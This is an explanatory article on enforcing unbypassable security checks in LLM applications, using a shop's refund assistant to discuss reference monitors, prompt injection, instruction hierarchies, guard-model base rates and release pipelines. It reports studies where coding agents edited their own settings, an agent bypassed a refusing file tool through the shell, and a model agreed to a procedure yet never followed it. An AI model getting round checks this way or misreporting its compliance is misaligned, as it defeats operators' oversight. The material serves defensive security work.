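# Enforcing security checks on large language model systems so that they cannot be bypassed

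## What makes a check on a language-model system impossible to bypass?

Organisations that write software run security checks at set points between a programmer's edit and the running service. For example, a scanner searches the code for passwords, a test suite runs, and a second engineer approves the change. A *check* is any step that inspects code, a prompt, an output or an action and returns a verdict. It becomes a *gate* when a failing verdict stops the next stage, such as a merge, a release or a payment. Over the past few years, many of the same organisations have built products around large language models, programs that generate text from text, and they now want gates on those products too. These products take in text from strangers while they run and may act on it, whereas a gate on code mostly judges static files.

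How well such a gate works depends on how good its verdicts are and on whether anything can get past it without a verdict. People easily confuse the two. The second question predates language models, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s.

### The parts of a language-model application

For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that handles tickets about late parcels and broken kettles. The assistant reads each ticket, looks up the order, drafts a reply and can issue a refund.

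A language model only takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, the *harness*, assembles the input, calls the model, reads the output, and repeats this until the task ends. Sometimes the output contains a request to run a function, such as looking up order 1182 or refunding 40 euros. This request is a *tool call*, and the harness carries it out by running ordinary code with ordinary credentials.

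The model receives text from several sources. The developers write the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that set the assistant's role, tone and rules. The *user input* is the ticket. *Retrieved text* is whatever the harness fetches, such as the order record, a page of the returns policy or a note from the courier. The interface to the model labels each piece with a role such as system, user or tool, but these labels are only conventions, as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out. The model processes everything as one stream of tokens (the word fragments it works with), and it learns which parts should take priority only through training. Training makes the model more likely to follow those priorities, but it doesn't create any built-in separation between instructions and data.

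This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The developer has set the model one task, and the attacker wants it to do another. Serpa and colleagues count the injection as successful if the model completes the attacker's task. Injection is direct when the attacker writes to the model as a user, and indirect when the attacker plants the instruction in content that the model later retrieves, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. At the shop, the ticket is the direct channel and the courier's note is an indirect one. The injected task need not look harmful. In Serpa and colleagues' example, a model that should summarise a book writes a cheesecake recipe. For the support assistant, the injected task would be to issue a refund. The assistant normally issues refunds, so the tool call alone may not look unusual.

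### One change, from commit to running service

Suppose the shop raises the limit for refunds without human approval from 50 to 100 euros. An engineer edits a line in the system prompt, a number in a configuration file and part of the refund function, then records the changes in the shared repository as a *commit*. A *build* server combines the repository, outside libraries and a fixed choice of model version into a package that can run. The *release* makes the package available to customers as a *running service*. The shop could place a check at any of these points.

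| Point | What a check could inspect | What a refusal would stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit | The edited prompt, the new limit, the refund code | The merge into the main branch |
| Build | Libraries, model version, packaged files | The finished package |
| Release | Replies to a fixed set of test tickets | The rollout to customers |
| Running service, input | The ticket and each piece of retrieved text | The call to the model |
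| Running service, output | The drafted reply | The sending of the reply |
| Running service, tool call | Amount, order and recipient of a refund | The payment |

Everything in the first three rows happens before any customer writes to the new version. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a system into 32 stages, from data collection to the running application, with a boundary wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they can reach or how they reach it. It puts end users in a separate category. They hold valid accounts, use the permitted interface and arrive after the deployment-time controls have run, so defending against them takes input validation, output filtering and permission control instead. The model is an analytical synthesis without measurements, but the point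 about timing hardly needs any, because a check at the commit cannot inspect a ticket that nobody has written yet. The release gate can confirm that the limit in the package is 100 euros, but not that later refunds stay within it.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a US Air Force panel on a similar problem, how to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The usual defence had been a barrier around the machine and everyone cleared to use it. That barrier did not protect against a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run programs inside it.

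The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of authorised uses. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the allowed operations in the cells. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor.

- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
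- It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, those programs have become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to full analysis.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

The last condition is strict. Anderson's report notes that if a team hired to break into a system finds no hole, the system's security is still unknown.

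The report then checked a real system against the list, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a monitor would. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and test intruders had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other system then on the market.

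*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) introduced the term *complete mediation* for the requirement that a monitor always run. The requirement covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also calls for scepticism about saving time by reusing an earlier decision, because the authority behind that decision may have changed.

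Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a protection mechanism should be simple, because unwanted access paths do not show up in normal use and only line-by-line inspection will find them. It should also refuse access by default and list what it permits. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which somebody then reports, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through while the system appears to work. They offered their principles as warnings, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble and deserves a careful look.

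### The three conditions at the refund desk

A refund gate for the support assistant could be a small service between the harness and the payment provider. It looks up the order in the shop's own database and calls the payment provider only if the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, the amount exceeds neither the price paid nor the limit, and no earlier refund exists.

Whether the gate is always invoked depends on where else the credential for the payment provider is stored. A nightly job that retries failed refunds might have its own copy, as might the page that managers use for special cases or the script that an engineer runs after an outage. The script is an example of the recovery and maintenance work that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. By Anderson's reasoning, any that do have a copy must either go through the gate or count as part of the security apparatus and get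 the same scrutiny. Saltzer and Schroeder's other two demands apply as well. The gate has to take the customer's identity from the login session and never from text that the model produced. And if the harness stores an approval for later use, that approval is out of date if the parcel turns up in the meantime.

A tamper-proof gate runs as a separate process, and neither the model nor the harness can change its rules. This protection is not always in place. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are programs that let a model edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. In their most permissive mode, all three edited their own settings files. The tests showed that the files were writable, but not that the programs then adopted the new settings. The gate's rules also need protection before they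 reach the running service, because anyone who can slip an unreviewed change into the commit, build or release stage can rewrite the gate without touching the service.

The gate can be verified because its four comparisons on numbers and identifiers are few enough to test exhaustively. Exhaustive testing would not be possible if the gate relied on a second language model to judge whether a refund seems fair.

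*Causality Laundering* (2026) makes a similar argument for ARM, a proxy that evaluates tool calls before they reach the real tools. ARM runs in a separate process, and its rules form four deterministic layers, any one of which can deny a call. The model has no other path to the tools, provided the operator has deployed the proxy as designed. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) generalises the point. When a monitor attaches to a declared list of tools, complete mediation is an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism. An auditor can read every line of the refund gate and still not know whether it is always invoked, because that depends on all the code outside the gate.

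### Why a rule in the system prompt meets none of them

The shop could much more easily write "never refund more than 100 euros" into the system prompt. Developers often write such rules. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of real system prompts, most of them leaked, counted 4,725 rule lines with emphatic markers such as NEVER or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concerned the use of tools, 478 concerned file editing and code safety, and only 56 concerned harmful content. The first two categories were the largest, and both cover the kind of action that a gate could check.

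Li and colleagues assessed rules of this sort against Anderson's three conditions and found that they met none of them. The 100-euro rule is text that influences the model's output, usually as intended. Nothing runs the rule before a payment, so if the output contains a refund of 400 euros, the harness will carry it out. The rule and the ticket are both part of the model's input, so text in the ticket can override the rule. The rule's effect also depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can examine case by case. Li and colleagues judge that training a model to rank the developer's instructions above everyone else's partly meets the first condition but neither of the other two.

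That audit rests on an argument about how models take in text, but counts of failures are consistent with it. Serpa and colleagues put a secret into the system prompt of 363 models with an instruction to protect it, and an AI agent directed by a researcher extracted the secret from 296. The other 67 can't be counted as having resisted, because 50 were still awaiting a result and the researchers had discarded 17. A single disclosure shows that a user's request took priority over the system prompt at least once, though not that the model leaks routinely.

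Failures also occur with no attacker present. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives models innocent requests that would have risky consequences if carried out in full. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, performed best in the test, but in half of its failures it had retrieved the relevant restriction before violating it. The other three models did the same in 41% to 44% of their failures.

Prompt rules can still be useful. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on coding benchmarks in which stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%. It also describes an evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, agreed to follow a procedure every time but never followed it. Prompt rules are therefore worth having for tone and routine conduct, but they are too unreliable for enforcing a payment limit. OWASP, a non-profit body for application security, states in *LLM07:2025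 System Prompt Leakage* that the system prompt should not serve as a security control.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states that "specification is not enforcement". It proves that an agent under a monitor keeps to a written contract. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor interprets each effect correctly, but it assumes nothing about how the language model behaves.

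### Skipped, ignored, wrong

A fraudulent refund can get through the shop's defences in three ways.

1. The refund skips the check. The nightly retry job pays it out and the gate never receives the request.
2. The system ignores the verdict. The gate refuses, but someone has configured it to write a warning to a log, and the payment goes ahead.
3. The verdict is wrong. A customer claims that a working kettle is broken, the amount is 40 euros, all four comparisons pass, and the gate approves.

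If a check is impossible to bypass, the system cannot skip it or ignore its result. This does not protect against a customer who lies. It also does not protect against a thief who has taken over a real customer's account, because Anderson's concept assumes that the system already knows who each user is.

KAIROS, a system designed by Hempel and colleagues, makes this division. It runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine with a monitor at the boundary. Confinement, as they define it, guarantees that every outside effect goes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. This guarantee holds however the model behaves, provided that the isolation is sound and leaves no other channel open. Authorisation, the choice of which effects to release, has no such guarantee, so they measure how well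 it works. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on tool-using agents, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. If confinement worked as designed, the remaining attacks succeeded because the monitor released their harmful effects.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion formally. It compares an agent open to injection with a reference agent that always follows its plan, both under the same monitor. When the comparison finds the first agent insecure, it is mostly because the monitor allowed an injected call that the reference agent could not have made. In those cases the monitor's verdict was wrong, so closing more routes would not have helped.

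These failures are easy to confuse in practice. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder. When Li and colleagues gave a real model a task that called for such a write, the model wrote the file in all five runs through the shell, the tool that runs system commands. In four of those runs, the file tool had refused first. Its refusals took effect, since that tool wrote nothing, so this was a skipped check rather than an ignored verdict. The shell had no check on such writes, so a stricter file tool would not have prevented them.

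### Coverage times detection

Two quantities describe how much a check stops. *Coverage* is the share of relevant events that reach it at all. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful events reaching it that it recognises. If every refusal takes effect, then

share of harmful events stopped = coverage × detection rate.

Multiplying 97% coverage by a 95% detection rate gives 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, or about 92.2%. The shop could spend its budget on a better detector or on closing the gaps in coverage. The options compare as follows for 10,000 harmful events.

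| Coverage | Detection rate | Never reach the check | Reach it and pass | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 95% | 300 | 485 | 9,215 (92.2%) |
| 97% | 99% | 300 | 97 | 9,603 (96.0%) |
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 500 | 9,500 (95.0%) |

On these figures, the better detector is ahead by one percentage point, so a company relying on the table would buy it and leave the nightly job unchanged.

The table assumes that harmful events are distributed across routes in the same proportions as all other events. That may be roughly true for accidents, but an attacker can choose the route. If *q* is the share of the attacker's events that take an uncovered path, the share stopped is (1 − *q*) × detection rate. In the first two rows of the table, *q* is 3%. An attacker who has found the retry job can raise *q* to 100%, which reduces the share stopped to zero with either the 95% or the 99% detector.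 Only the row with full coverage has no uncovered path for the attacker to choose.

The risk from a 3% gap therefore depends on who can steer events into it. A maintenance script that two engineers start by hand is a modest risk, but a retry job that picks up any refund with a certain error code is a serious one if a customer can trigger the error. A gap can also be used without malice. In the Gemini CLI runs, a model with a task to finish used the uncovered tool five times out of five.

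Even when the gate covers every refund, its 95% catch rate is not a guaranteed minimum, because an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, fourteen attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. But with full coverage, every attempt must pass through the gate, where the shop can log it, count it and suspend the account after the third refusal. If the retry job could issue refunds without going through the gate, the shop would have no refusals to count for them.

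## Why is natural language harder to check than code?

A gate that checks every refund must also decide correctly which ones to allow. How often it does depends on what it inspects and what kind of program does the inspecting. The phrase "code-level check" is ambiguous between the two, since it can mean a check on code, such as a scan of the refund function, or a check that ordinary code performs, such as comparing an amount with a limit.

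A *rule-based check* is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict for the same input. A *model-based check* gets its verdict from a trained classifier or a language model. Either can inspect code or natural language, which gives four combinations.

| Material | Rules inspect it | A model inspects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Static analysis: a tool reads the refund function without running it and reports unsafe database queries | Model review: a language model reads an engineer's change and points out likely flaws |
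| Natural language | Pattern matching: a filter searches each ticket for phrases on a list | Guard model: a separate model reads each ticket and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection |

A team that has relied on static analysis and then buys a guard model is checking natural language rather than code, and doing so with a model rather than fixed rules. If the results disappoint, the team can easily blame the model for problems caused by the language. The table does not cover tool calls, because they are structured even when a language model writes them. A refund request, for example, consists of named fields with numbers and identifiers, so rules can check it.

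### The same mistake in a query and in a prompt

Suppose the shop's staff can look up orders by surname. The program builds a command in SQL, the language that most databases use, by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

This works for Miller. For O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command, which is invalid SQL and causes an error. A customer's name has accidentally changed the structure of the command. In an *SQL injection*, an attacker chooses the text so that the leftover part forms a valid command.

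The repair is a *parameterised query*:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?"
database.execute(query, [surname])
```

Now the program hands over the command and the name separately. The database parses the command while there is still only a question mark where the name will go. This settles what the command does, which is to read one table and compare one column with one value. The name arrives afterwards, as a value, and never goes through the parser. It could contain apostrophes, SQL keywords or an entire second command, and the database would merely search for a customer with a very odd surname. The method involves no judgement about whether a name looks suspicious, so nobody has to foresee the attacks. (It protects only the structure of the command. An employee who types the wrong surname still sees the wrong customer's orders.)

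Here is how a program might build a prompt for the support assistant:

```
prompt = "Summarise the complaint and name the order. Ticket: " + ticket
```

This is built the same way as the first query. The shop can put the ticket in a separate message with the user role, which looks like the parameterised version, but role labels don't divide the model's single stream of tokens. With no parser to fix the task before the ticket arrives, the model works out its task and the ticket's meaning in the same computation.

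The second difference, which better engineering would not remove, is that a ticket has to influence what the assistant does, whereas a surname never needs to influence what a query does. "Please cancel the second kettle and refund the first" is data, because it comes from a customer, but it is also a request that the shop may want to fulfil. So the shop can't just tell the model to ignore every instruction in a ticket. It wants the assistant to act on some requests and not others, depending on what they mean.

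### An inherently confusable deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals against treating the two problems as alike. He had noticed that people with web security experience did so and expected a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles instructions and data differently, so the fix can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Detecting injections, marking data and training a model to rank instructions all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

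David C suggests a different comparison, with the *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The support assistant fits this description, since it can make payments and customers can't. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that the risk of confusion persists and designers should plan for it.

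Designers should then assume that an attacker who controls part of the model's input can use every tool the model has. At the shop, the worst case is whatever a stranger could do with direct access to the refund function and the order database. The most useful protections are therefore limits that ordinary code places on the system's actions. David C relays a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading a ticket, the assistant could look up that customer's orders but nobody else's. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

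He recommends marking data as a way to make attacks harder, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* summarised him as arguing that detection, training and marking are doomed to failure. He is wary of any product that claims to stop injection altogether, and of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may be visible.

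The post contains no measurements, and its central claim is partly a forecast. We can test that claim by looking at the best attempts to give language models something like a parameterised query.

### Marking data in a way that text cannot forge

The simplest way to mark data is to put the ticket between delimiters and tell the model that everything inside is material to read. Delimiters are also text, so a ticket can contain fake ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

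*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) puts the mark inside the model instead. A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Normally the word "refund" has the same embedding in the system prompt and in a ticket. ASIDE changes the embedding of every data token by splitting the list into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The surrounding program decides which tokens count as data, and nothing written in the ticket can undo the rotation. The researchers trained the models on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks, to teach them what the rotation meant.

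They compared ASIDE with models that had delimiters and an explanatory prompt. On one benchmark, which hides instructions in text, the average share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, and on a variant of that test with unfamiliar attacks from 45% to 36%. These are real gains from a very small change, but the attack rates are still far from zero. The mark is tamper-proof, but the model still has to learn to treat marked text as data, and nothing prevents it from acting on a rotated instruction, whereas a database cannot execute a value at all. The experiments also used fairly small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method requires access to the model's internals. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that separation by fine-tuning requires the ability to train the model, which a company that rents one over the internet usually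 lacks.

Could a better version of the same idea give a guarantee? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to have proved that it could not, as long as trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal computation. Part of their argument concerns *provenance*, here the question of where a piece of text came from. Imagine an observer who sees one list of numbers from inside the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

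error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sources look from inside the model. It is 0 if both produce the same lists equally often and 1 if they never produce the same list. At a TV of 0.98, even the best observer is wrong 1% of the time, and only a TV of exactly 1 gives no errors.

For ordinary embeddings the overlap is certain, because "refund" has the same embedding whichever source it comes from. But ASIDE is designed to remove this overlap, and a model can also use context. This part of the argument therefore depends on whether the two sources still overlap deeper in the model, after it has combined each word with its surroundings. Pant and colleagues assume that they do, but don't prove it. They also argue that finite training can't certify the model's behaviour on endlessly many ways of encoding the same content. That is a good reason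 not to promise perfection, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail. Their theorem also exempts systems that enforce separation by construction, including those in which an external policy engine, such as the refund gate, authorises tool calls.

### Training models to rank instructions

Most commercial effort has gone into a different approach, the *instruction hierarchy*, in which the model learns to rank system instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. In *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define this as a procedure that starts with all possible responses and applies the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. Each instruction narrows the set of acceptable responses, unless that would leave none, in which case the model should ignore the instruction. If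 the system prompt caps refunds at 100 euros, the model should honour a customer's request for a reply in French, which is compatible with the cap, but disregard a demand for a 400-euro refund.

To train OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini in this policy, the researchers had a second model write conflicting messages, try them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise them after each result. A short Python script graded every response, so they didn't need a fallible judge. After training, the model withstood 100% of injections on a fixed internal test, up from 44%.

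That figure alone does not show that the problem was solved. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks such as protecting a PIN, offered bounties for success, and let them refine their attempts. This is an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker responds to how the defence behaves.

| Model under attack | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
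| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second copy checking each reply | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training made attacks much more laborious, which is very useful in practice, but they remained possible even on simple tasks. The perfect score on the fixed test did not reveal the remaining 11.7%.

The ranking also works much better in some models than in others. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over text in a tool result only 69.6% of the time. For the shop, the courier's note may therefore be a more dangerous channel than the ticket. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the conflicts with tool results, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. A detailed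 warning in the system prompt helped only some models. It raised xAI's Grok 4.20 from 31.0% with no warning to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 stayed at about 5%.

The perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6 is the strongest evidence against David C's pessimism, because it shows that a model can reliably ignore a wide range of injected instructions. However, McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security vendor HiddenLayer, built their conflicts from templates and did not adapt them to the models. The OpenAI experiment showed that a fixed test like this can miss a lot.

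There are also signs that a model can contain a ranking that doesn't determine what it does. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested conflicts between system prompts and users over format, wording and style. Of the eight models tested, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user and some were unaffected by which channel an instruction came through. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which side it would follow. In a test on four conflicts, altering that activity raised genuine compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%.

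Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent that follows no outside instructions can still copy harmful data into a tool call. For example, the assistant may issue a refund because of a false claim in the courier's note that a parcel was lost, even though the note contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Similarly, the parameterised query runs exactly as intended even though the employee's surname is wrong.

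The evidence so far supports David C's advice. Marking and ranking reduce the number of successful injections, sometimes to zero on a fixed test, but neither guarantees that a model won't treat input as an instruction, whatever the input says. His prediction that no method will ever guarantee this has been neither proven nor disproven.

### What an analyser of code cannot decide

Even so, code is not easy to check in general. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

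The refund limit illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a perfect analyser could tell, for any program, whether it ever pays out more than 100 euros. For any program *P* that has nothing to do with payments, we could write a second program that runs *P* and then pays out 400 euros. The second program breaks the limit only if *P* eventually finishes. The analyser could therefore determine whether *P* ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *P*.

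Real tools inevitably miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or fail to reach a verdict on some programs, and many do all three. An analyser that looks for unsafe queries may flag a joined query even though the shop's own function has already removed everything but letters from the surname. It may also miss an unsafe query because the program reads part of it from a configuration file while running.

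But Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, and the shop only has to judge its own. It can also require its engineers to write code that is easy to judge. For example, a rule could demand that every database query in the source code be fixed text with question marks for the values. Rice's theorem does not apply to this rule, because the rule is about how the program is written rather than how it behaves, and a fairly simple tool can enforce it. The rule will reject some harmless code, which the engineer can then rewrite in ten minutes.

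The shop has no such power over its customers. It could replace the ticket with a form that has a field for the order number and a menu of complaints, and where this is enough, it is probably the better choice. But such a form leaves little for a language model to do. If customers may write whatever they like, the check has to cope with any text, including text written to fool it.

### What a model recognises and a pattern misses

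Model-based checks are useful for natural language because a pattern finds only what somebody has thought to list, and the same request can be written in any number of ways. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared a filter based on keywords and text patterns with several trained detectors. In the main test, everything the filter flagged was an attack, but it caught only 3.5% of the attacks. A detector that the researchers trained from DeBERTa, a small language model, caught 98.4% at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

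The comparison somewhat overstates the trained detector's advantage. The filter was only a lower bound, the test attacks came from the same sources as the training data, and nobody revised them to get past the detector. Still, the trained detector can recognise a new wording that resembles the thousands of examples it has seen. A longer list of phrases would not give the filter this ability, because each new pattern covers only the wordings that fit it. Similarly, a model reviewing code may detect that a refund function never confirms who owns the order, even if nobody has written a rule for that flaw.

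The drawback of using a language model as the checker is that it also reads the hostile text. *ResumeShield* cites work arguing that a language model is an unreliable injection detector because it has the same tendency to follow instructions that it is meant to guard against. A model that reviews code is similarly exposed, since it reads the comments as well as the statements.

### A million requests and 100 attacks

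Even a guard model that resists such manipulation can flag far more harmless requests than attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its guard model has a detection rate of 95% and a *false-alarm rate* of 1%, meaning it flags one harmless request in a hundred.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
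| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The guard raises 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 0.94%, are correct. This percentage is the guard's *precision*. If an employee needed two minutes for each alarm, finding the 95 attacks would take about 336 hours.

Most people overestimate a guard that is right 95% or 99% of the time because they overlook the *base rate*, the share of requests that are attacks. Axelsson (1999) applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. He also thought a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn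 to ignore all of them.

By the same calculation, reducing false alarms would improve the guard's precision more than catching more attacks. If the shop's guard caught all 100 attacks, its precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be right, the guard could flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500.

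Measurements on real detectors show the same pattern. Shire and Kim calculated that with 999 harmless inputs per attack, their two best detectors would have a precision of 7.0% and 3.8%, although both had looked nearly perfect on a test with roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that when 2% of the agents' runs contained an attack, a detector set to catch 80% of attacks raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That detector had a respectable AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not reveal this problem.

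Real detectors may perform worse than the shop's imaginary guard. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several injection detectors on a mixture of attacks and harmless text that differed from the detectors' training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. At the highest of those detection rates, the shop would find 12 or 13 of its 100 attacks among about 10,000 alarms. The false-alarm rate also depends on what people write about. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless inputs but 31% of harmless questions that touched on security or on instructions to a model. A kettle shop would receive few such questions, but a software company's help desk may receive many.

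A guard with low precision can still be useful if its false alarms cause little inconvenience. If the guard blocks whatever it flags, 9,999 honest customers get no answer. *PromptShield* (2025) questions whether any provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. If an alarm only means that the customer has to log in again before a refund, the shop might accept all 9,999 false alarms. A rule that compares the refund amount with the limit does not have this problem, because a refund of 101 euros is over a limit of 100 however rare such refunds are.

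Another option is to check only high-stakes decisions, because attacks make up a larger share of those. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does a similar calculation for impersonation in calls and messages, suggests this approach. Suppose 20,000 of the shop's million requests lead to a refund, and these include 90 of the 100 attacks. If the guard inspects only these requests, it raises about 85 true alarms and 199 false ones, so its precision rises from under 1% to 30%. But it never inspects the other ten attacks, which might be attempts to obtain another customer's address.

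## What can be enforced before release?

The shop can't know what its customers will write, but it can control what goes into the assistant. Ordinary software can block a release until the system prompt, the model version and the refund limit have all passed their checks. For example, to raise the refund limit from 50 to 100 euros, an engineer rewrites one line of the system prompt on her laptop, and the new line then has to reach the running service.

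### From the laptop to the main branch

A *pre-commit hook* is a script that runs on the engineer's laptop whenever she records a commit. It can search the prompt for passwords and confirm that the file is well formed. It responds within seconds and can catch a password before it enters the shared history. But the engineer controls the laptop, so she can leave the hook uninstalled, edit it, or skip it with a standard option. She can also change the prompt on the repository's web page, where the hook does not run. The check is advisory, because by Anderson's conditions it is neither tamper-proof nor always invoked.

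The server that hosts the repository can enforce checks more reliably than the laptop can, because nobody can change the shared main branch without it. The engineer uploads her commit to a side branch and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge it into the main branch. The server then starts the checks on machines that she does not administer. If the main branch is a *protected branch*, the server rejects direct uploads to it and blocks the merge until the required checks have passed and a second person has approved. The scanner may be the same program that ran on the laptop, but if it is a required check, a failed scan blocks the merge.

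The protection a protected branch provides depends on its settings. If the engineer adds a commit after the approval, the approval should lapse, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's point about reusing old decisions. The checks should also run on the change combined with the current main branch. If one engineer raises the refund limit to 100 euros while another allows two refunds per order, each change could pass alone, but together they allow 200 euros per order. GitHub reports a job as successful when the job's own conditions cause it to be skipped, so a badly written condition can let a change through without running a required check. Administrators can often bypass these requirements unless the shop removes that right.

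### Who owns the gate

The checks are usually defined in a file in the same repository as the prompts they test. A pull request could therefore change a prompt and loosen the test that prompt would have failed, and a tired reviewer might approve both. A language-model agent working in the pipeline with an engineer's permissions could make the same changes.

The shop can require its security team to approve any change to those files, or keep them in a separate repository that the assistant's developers can read but not edit. The server should also load the check definitions from that repository or from the main branch, never from the pull request being checked.

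Batzolis and colleagues describe how one intruder who took over the pipeline's automation could insert a poisoned model, alter the records so that it appeared to have passed evaluation, switch off the guard settings and silence the alerts. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to give the pipeline, the policy and the logs different owners with different credentials. That may be impossible in a company with three engineers, but it still helps if nobody can change the policy alone.

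### Scanning for secrets and vulnerable libraries

Secret scanners look for passwords and access keys. Many keys have a recognisable format, so pattern matching works well for them. For the rest, scanners flag long strings that look random. Prompts need scanning as much as code does, because an engineer who pastes a real request into a prompt as an example may paste the key with it, and Serpa and colleagues' experiment showed how readily models reveal secrets in their prompts. Deleting the key in the next commit leaves it in the history, so the shop has to cancel the key and issue a new one. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends continuously monitoring every development environment for unencrypted secrets.

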